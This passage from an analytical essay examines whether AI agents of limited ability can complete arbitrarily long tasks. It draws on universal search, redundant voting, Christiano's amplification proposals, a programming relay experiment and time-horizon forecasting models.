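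The argument also leaves out the main benefit of splitting a task, which is that the agent can check and retry each piece. Even with k = 0.7, an agent that can verify its 4-hour pieces and retry the failed ones needs about 58 hours of work to complete the 40-hour task. An agent that can check only the finished task, and starts over when it fails, needs about 250 hours. Both figures assume that the check catches every error and that each retry is independent of earlier attempts. If the agent fails the same piece every time, splitting the task identifies that piece but doesn't help the agent complete it.

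## Whether an agent of limited ability can finish any problem

An agent may be able to finish long tasks in some of the following senses but not others. It finishes *eventually* if it completes the task with probability one given unlimited time. It finishes *in proportional time* if its expected time roughly doubles when the number of steps doubles. It finishes *on a budget* if some fixed allowance of time per step gives it at least a fixed chance of success, such as 50%, however long the task is.

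In Kwa's model, an agent with two approaches and α = 0.25 eventually finishes every task, but its typical time grows with the square of the number of steps. An agent that misreads one task in ten and works steadily on the rest finishes 90% of tasks within a time budget but never finishes the others. The most demanding standard is that expected time be proportional to the number of steps. If the expected time is 3 minutes per step, the agent completes at least half of its tasks within 6 minutes per step, because a positive quantity exceeds twice its mean at most half of the time.

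Task size here means the number of steps a task requires, which can differ from the number an agent takes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. "Any problem" also needs a limit, because some problems have no general solution. For example, no program can determine for every program whether it will ever stop. The useful question is therefore whether a limited agent can finish any problem that a more able one could.

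### A small controller with unlimited memory

In 1936, Alan Turing described a machine that can use a fixed set of rules and an unlimited tape to run any program written on the tape. A language model with a fixed context and unlimited files could do the same if it followed the program's instructions without error, so a small context alone does not limit which programs it can run.

Without outside storage, a limited context can prevent an agent from finishing a problem. A context of B bits can distinguish at most 2^B situations, so an agent that needs more than B bits of its earlier results must lose some of them. *IterResearch* (2025) describes a research agent that works from a report of limited size instead of its full history. Its developers trained it on runs of up to 32 turns and ran it for up to 2,048. They argue that it can handle arbitrarily complex tasks if the situations it meets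 remain similar. That condition is hard to guarantee, and a report of limited size can't hold findings that keep growing.

A limited agent with the right program and enough storage can finish a problem in time roughly proportional to the program's running time, if it makes no errors. But the agent is then only carrying out instructions, and whoever wrote the program solved the problem. MAKER made its million moves this way, following a strategy the researchers supplied. If nobody has a program, the agent must find one itself.

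### Searching for the program

Leonid Levin and Ray Solomonoff showed that an agent can find a program without any insight, provided that it can check answers. The search runs all possible programs at once and gives a program of L bits a fraction 2^(−L) of the time, so short programs run fastest. It stops when the checker accepts an answer. Suppose a solver A, which is ℓ(A) bits long, would need time T_A by itself. The search has given A that much time once the total reaches 2^ℓ(A) × T_A, so its own time T_U satisfies

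T_U ≤ 2^ℓ(A) × T_A.

*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) extends this result from ordinary programs to language models that reason in text. The factor 2^ℓ(A) depends on the solver A, not on the size of the problem, so if A solves a family of problems in proportional time, the universal search does too.

The factor can still make the search useless. A program of 100 bits is about as long as 12 characters of text. If that program solves a problem in one second, the bound on the search time is about three trillion times the age of the universe.

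Training can reduce the factor. Achille and Soatto prove that the maximum speed-up from training doubles with each bit of information the training data share with the solution. If the agent already has 90 of the 100 bits, the bound falls to about 17 minutes.

A long task may need a new program at each step, in which case each step has its own slowdown factor. If the number of missing bits is exponentially distributed across steps, the search times have a power-law tail, as in the earlier argument about missing information. If the mean search time is infinite, universal search still finishes eventually, but not in time proportional to the length of the task.

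The checker is an equally serious limitation. A search through every short program is likely to find wrong ones that pass because the tests have gaps. Achille and Soatto acknowledge that their theory covers a narrow class of problems, and that in many real problems an agent must also learn what counts as success.

### Reliable work from unreliable parts

Both results assume the agent carries out instructions correctly. In the 1950s, John von Neumann showed how to compute reliably with parts that sometimes fail, including the parts that check the others.

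Suppose three workers each do every step. Each reads all three previous results, takes the majority answer and carries out the next step, with an independent 1% chance of error. The correct result is lost only if at least two workers err at the same step, which happens about 0.03% of the time. The 50% horizon is then about 2,300 steps, compared with 69 for a single worker. It rises to about 70,000 steps with five workers and 1.6 billion with eleven.

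A team with a fixed number of workers has a finite horizon, so by a strict standard it can't finish tasks of every length on a fixed budget per step. In practice the shortfall is small, because the number of workers needed grows only with the logarithm of the task's length. Going from thousands of steps to a billion takes only a few times as many workers.

Like voting, this works only if the workers' errors are largely independent and each worker is usually right. The step that reads out the final answer can also fail, so the whole system is never more reliable than that step.

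### Many short efforts

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a less blind way to extend a limited agent. In *Capability amplification* (2016), he asks what many copies of an agent could achieve together if each worked only briefly. An agent that doesn't know whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water may know how much of each dissolves in a litre, so it can have copies answer those two questions and then compare the amounts.

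In the most general version, the agents share a large external memory, create more agents and run programs on the data stored there. They can also send each other pointers, short references to stored data, so an agent can pass on a document too long for any of them to read.

Christiano's hardest example is a textbook on general relativity, written by people who each work for one day and have never encountered calculus. Perhaps none of them could learn the theory in a day. In that case, they would have to write correct sentences about it without anyone in the group understanding it. Christiano calls this a hard problem and does not offer a solution.

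*Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) describes a related scheme in which a person can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. A reader asked what such a group could do with ten levels if each person worked for a day and asked ten questions. Christiano guessed that the group could go roughly from no calculus to general relativity, at least if the members could use pointers, but said that most people were less optimistic. The reader objected that a day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus.

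Ten levels would contain about 1.1 billion people and take about three million years of work. If one answer in 100 were wrong, the group would produce 11 million wrong answers, so it would need a way to catch them. Even if Christiano's guess is right, it suggests only that such groups might finish eventually, after far more work than one person who could learn the subject would need.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI alignment researcher, doubts even that. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he imagines agents that last one day, long enough to learn algebra. He asks how they could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that is difficult to explain to anyone who doesn't understand calculus. He sees no way for them to succeed except by blindly operating a machine that runs a more intelligent program. Christiano replied that they disagree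 about how far people can split up intellectual work, and that experiments on simple tasks should settle it.

Turing's result doesn't resolve the dispute, because Yudkowsky accepts that simple agents can operate a universal machine. Christiano's proposal also requires the agents to work out what the machine should do, using only what each can understand in a day.

#### A programming relay

An experiment in late 2018 tested a simpler arrangement, in which each of 103 volunteer programmers worked on a mathematical programming problem for ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone new. A person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. In 48 hours of combined work, the volunteers started 40 problems and solved four.

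This result is weak evidence against splitting work. The volunteers spent an average of 72 minutes on each problem, and 15 of the problems never had more than five people in the chain. The volunteers were also new to working this way. The organizers concluded only that relays of inexperienced players were probably less efficient than people working alone.

In the longest relay, 41 people failed to solve a problem, and a single wrong line of code remained until the end. Finding it required understanding both the problem and a complicated program, which was difficult in ten minutes. One participant sometimes spent the whole turn reading what earlier people had tried. Participants made the most progress when someone had left a clear next step that they could do without understanding the whole problem.

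If each newcomer spends r of their ten minutes reading the notes, the relay needs 10/(10 − r) times as many turns as it would without reading. At r = 5 it needs twice as many, at r = 9 ten times as many, and at r = 10 it never finishes. A relay can therefore get stuck even if nobody makes a mistake, because the notes can grow until reading them takes the whole turn. Language models read much faster than people, so this may slow them less, but their contexts are also limited.

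### Work that does not fit into pieces

Christiano describes a problem that no amount of teamwork can solve. Suppose a person's brain assigns a random 0 or 1 to every possible sequence of bits, and the only way to learn the value for a sequence is to read it to that person, one bit per second. If nobody can work for longer than N seconds, no team can find the value for a sequence of N + 1 bits, however many sessions it uses, because the values for shorter sequences give no information about it.

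Real knowledge is seldom random like this, but people may be able to use some of it only when they see a great deal at once. An editor might notice that a novel's ending contradicts its tone, though no single chapter shows the problem. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano warns that limiting how much people can read at a time keeps them from using any knowledge or skill they can apply only to larger inputs. He leaves open whether large enough teams can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning.

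A task can also be short for a person and still depend on wide context. One of METR's own software issues required adding simple comments to ten files, which took a maintainer less than five minutes. Kwa and colleagues report that AI models failed it in all 30 runs. They suggest that the models had trouble with the wider context of a real codebase rather than with the tools. Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the example doesn't show that current agents still have this difficulty.

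#### The cost of finding a split

Even when a task can be split, someone has to find the split. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (2022) finds that people choose subtasks partly by how much planning those subtasks save. Someone planning a route to the post office might first aim for a familiar café, because the rest of the route is easy to work out from there. Comparing possible splits also takes planning, so finding a good one is itself a subtask.

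If the time needed to find a split has a heavy tail, making the subtasks easier doesn't remove that tail. Suppose each subtask takes 2 minutes on average, the agent must find a new split for every ten subtasks, and the time to find a split has a tail exponent of 0.5. For 100 subtasks, carrying them out takes about 200 minutes and finding the ten splits typically takes 351 minutes. For 1,000 subtasks, carrying them out takes about 2,000 minutes, but finding the 100 splits typically takes 24 days. The agent still finishes eventually, but it spends nearly all of its time finding splits.

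### Errors that nobody can undo

A constant chance of an unrecoverable error at each step is a more fundamental limit than slowness. As the task grows, the chance of success falls towards zero, and more time doesn't help. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that the error rate can't fall below zero, while the horizon has no upper limit. With a constant error rate, the horizon is infinite only if that rate is exactly zero.

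The error rate need not stay constant, however. Suppose the agent checks later steps more carefully, so that its chance of an unrecoverable error at step j is 1% divided by j. Its chance of success still falls towards zero as the task gets longer, but the 50% horizon is about 10^30 steps. If the chance of error is instead 1% divided by j², the agent has a 98% chance of never making such an error, however long the task is. If the checks are independent, the extra checking needed at step j grows only with the logarithm of j.

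Many steps can't cause irreversible damage. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes. Only two changed anything outside the run. One renamed an account, and the other sent a message to the wrong person. If each external action had a 1% chance of being a fatal mistake and the agent could repair everything else, its half-life would be 69 external actions, or about 3,400 actions at the same ratio. Asking a person to approve only the external actions could therefore remove much of the risk without slowing most of the work.

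Errors that an agent could have repaired can also become permanent. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) warns that unchecked errors compound over long runs while the agent's compressed memory hides the evidence. If a summary states a wrong result as fact and the agent can't return to the original, later checks will compare new work with the mistake. Unlimited memory helps only if the agent keeps the original records and can find the relevant one.

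### Teams and learners in Kwa's model

Kwa's threshold applies to one agent with a fixed number of approaches. His model can be extended to teams and to agents that learn, though the calculations here are not his.

Suppose M agents work on the same subtask and each knows Q approaches that none of the others knows. When one finishes, it shares the result and they all move on to the next subtask. The team then behaves like one agent with QM approaches, so

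P(T > x) = x^(−αQM).

With α = 0.25, an agent with two approaches has a tail exponent of 0.5, below the threshold. Two such agents together have an exponent of exactly 1, and three have 1.5, above the threshold. The typical time to finish 100 subtasks falls from 24 days for one agent to four and a half hours for three. Even when the time of all three agents is added up, the total is much less than 24 days.

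The agents have to share each result as soon as they have it. If three agents each attempted the whole task separately, the fastest would typically need about a week for 100 subtasks. The time needed would still grow with the square of the number of subtasks, because every agent would run into very slow subtasks of its own.

If an approach takes the same time whichever copy uses it, a thousand copies that know the same approaches have the same exponent as one, so adding copies doesn't get them across the threshold. Agents that know partly different approaches contribute only the ones the others lack. Ten agents that each know two approaches from the same set of three have a combined exponent of 0.75, which is still below the threshold. Copies do help when delays come from luck in each attempt, because each copy then has its own chance of being quick.

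A varied team can still get stuck on a subtask that is hard for every agent. With the shared difficulty factor described earlier, the team's exponent is the smaller of γ and αQM. At γ = 0.8, the mean is infinite no matter how many agents the team has.

#### Learning during the task

Suppose a single agent starts with two approaches and learns a new one after every ten subtasks. It crosses the threshold after 30 subtasks, when it learns its fifth approach. The first ten subtasks typically take about six hours in total, but eventually each subtask takes little more than a minute. On a long enough task, the slow start hardly matters, and the agent finishes within a budget.

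The expected time is still infinite, because even one subtask with a tail exponent of 0.5 has an infinite mean. So an agent can be very likely to finish a long task at a steady pace without meeting the standard for proportional time.

Learning requires the agent to keep what it learns. In a design like MAKER's, where no call sees the history of the task, an agent could learn a new approach only by storing it where later calls could find it.

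#### Subtasks that become harder

Later subtasks may also be harder than earlier ones. In a growing program, for example, each repair has to work with everything already built. If α falls from 0.25 to 0.125 during the task, the threshold rises from four approaches to eight. An agent with six approaches starts above the threshold and ends below it. An agent keeps up if its Q rises at least as fast as 1/α.

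Total time can grow faster than the number of subtasks even above the threshold. Suppose the mean duration rises steadily from 2 minutes for the first subtask to 200 minutes for the hundredth. The expected total for 100 subtasks is then 10,100 minutes, instead of 200 if the mean had stayed at 2. The expected total grows roughly with the square of the number of subtasks, although every subtask has a finite mean.

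### The dispute over an infinite time horizon

In an appendix, Kwa and colleagues argue that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have an infinite time horizon. If a system succeeds at least X% of the time on every task that expert humans can do, however long the task, its X% horizon is infinite. They add that such a system could do tasks that take people arbitrarily long, but would not be arbitrarily capable. Since an exponential trend never reaches infinity, they conclude that the trend in time horizons would have to become faster than exponential before such a system arrived.

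The conclusion follows from the premise, but the premise already assumes success on tasks of every length. A system that matched people's success rates in METR's data would still have a finite 50% horizon, because those rates fall well below 50% on long tasks. The contractors may have given up on tasks that a determined team would have finished, but then the system would have to match the team.

The opposing argument depends on why AI agents fail at long tasks. One of METR's eight-hour tasks is to achieve a 30-fold speedup in a program that tests trading strategies. It is harder than METR's shortest tasks and has more steps. A sufficiently able agent might no longer fail because a task is too hard, but it could still make random mistakes. If the rate of unrecoverable mistakes never reached zero, its success rate would fall towards zero as tasks got longer, and its horizon would be finite.

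That argument is right for a constant error rate, but it doesn't apply to an agent that lowers its error rate on longer tasks by checking its work more. Whether an agent passes also depends on how the task is scored. Suppose an agent gets 90% of the parts of a task right and passes if at least 80% are right. It passes 93% of tasks with ten parts and 99.9% of those with 100, because the share it gets right varies less on longer tasks. If every part must be right, it almost never passes a task with 100 parts.

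An infinite horizon could result from the choice of tasks. Fithian and Nguyen see no a priori reason for human time and difficulty to have the same relationship in tasks longer than the current ones. If difficulty stopped rising beyond some length, an agent able to do tasks of that length could do longer ones equally well, so a small gain in ability would take its horizon from finite to infinite. If difficulty rose more steeply, horizons could stall while ability kept improving.

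#### What forecasts assume

We can forecast the next few years without settling whether an agent of limited ability can finish any problem. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated an exponential trend and estimated that AI would reach a horizon of one month (167 working hours) around mid-2029. That horizon is fewer than four doublings beyond the 16 hours that METR's current suite can measure.

Longer forecasts depend much more on whether the doubling time stays constant. If each doubling took 92% as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would take only 12.5 times as long as the first. If the first took seven months, the horizon would become infinite in a little over seven years, whereas with a constant doubling time it would always stay finite.

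The AI Futures timelines model includes a setting for how much easier or harder each doubling becomes. With the other settings at their defaults, changing this value from 0.92 (each doubling is easier than the last) to 1 (no change) moved the predicted arrival of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. People who accept METR's argument have a reason to choose a value below 1, and those who expect random mistakes to remain the main limit have a reason to choose 1. METR's data so far fit both kinds of trend.

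### Scale, checking and human help

The longest successful runs had easy steps, reliable checks or a plan supplied by people, so they are poor evidence about unaided work. MAKER had easy steps and a supplied strategy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, as another example of a task that is long but not very difficult. Its runs exceed 20 million tokens, but each decision is simple.

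GPT-6 Astra's solutions to open Erdős problems are better evidence of ability, because nobody supplied a proof strategy. But Lean could check every proof, so the model could safely try many ideas and discard the failures. Models did poorly at designing new AI evaluations for METR, a task with no such check.

Kwa and colleagues saw the same weakness in earlier models, which often could not tell whether their solutions were correct when they had no tests or other easy way to check. Two of the tasks that were hardest for their length required an agent to work out a hidden function when each test of it took substantial resources. Retries, voting and universal search are much less useful when the agent can't easily find out which attempt was right.

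Human time alone doesn't capture this difference. A more informative measure might be how long each person would have to stay on a project if new people could take over, with total labor limited to perhaps 100 times the usual amount. A year of programming with good tests might need only a few days from each person, because newcomers could read the code and check their changes. A shorter research project might need months from one person if the next step made sense only to someone who understood all the earlier work.
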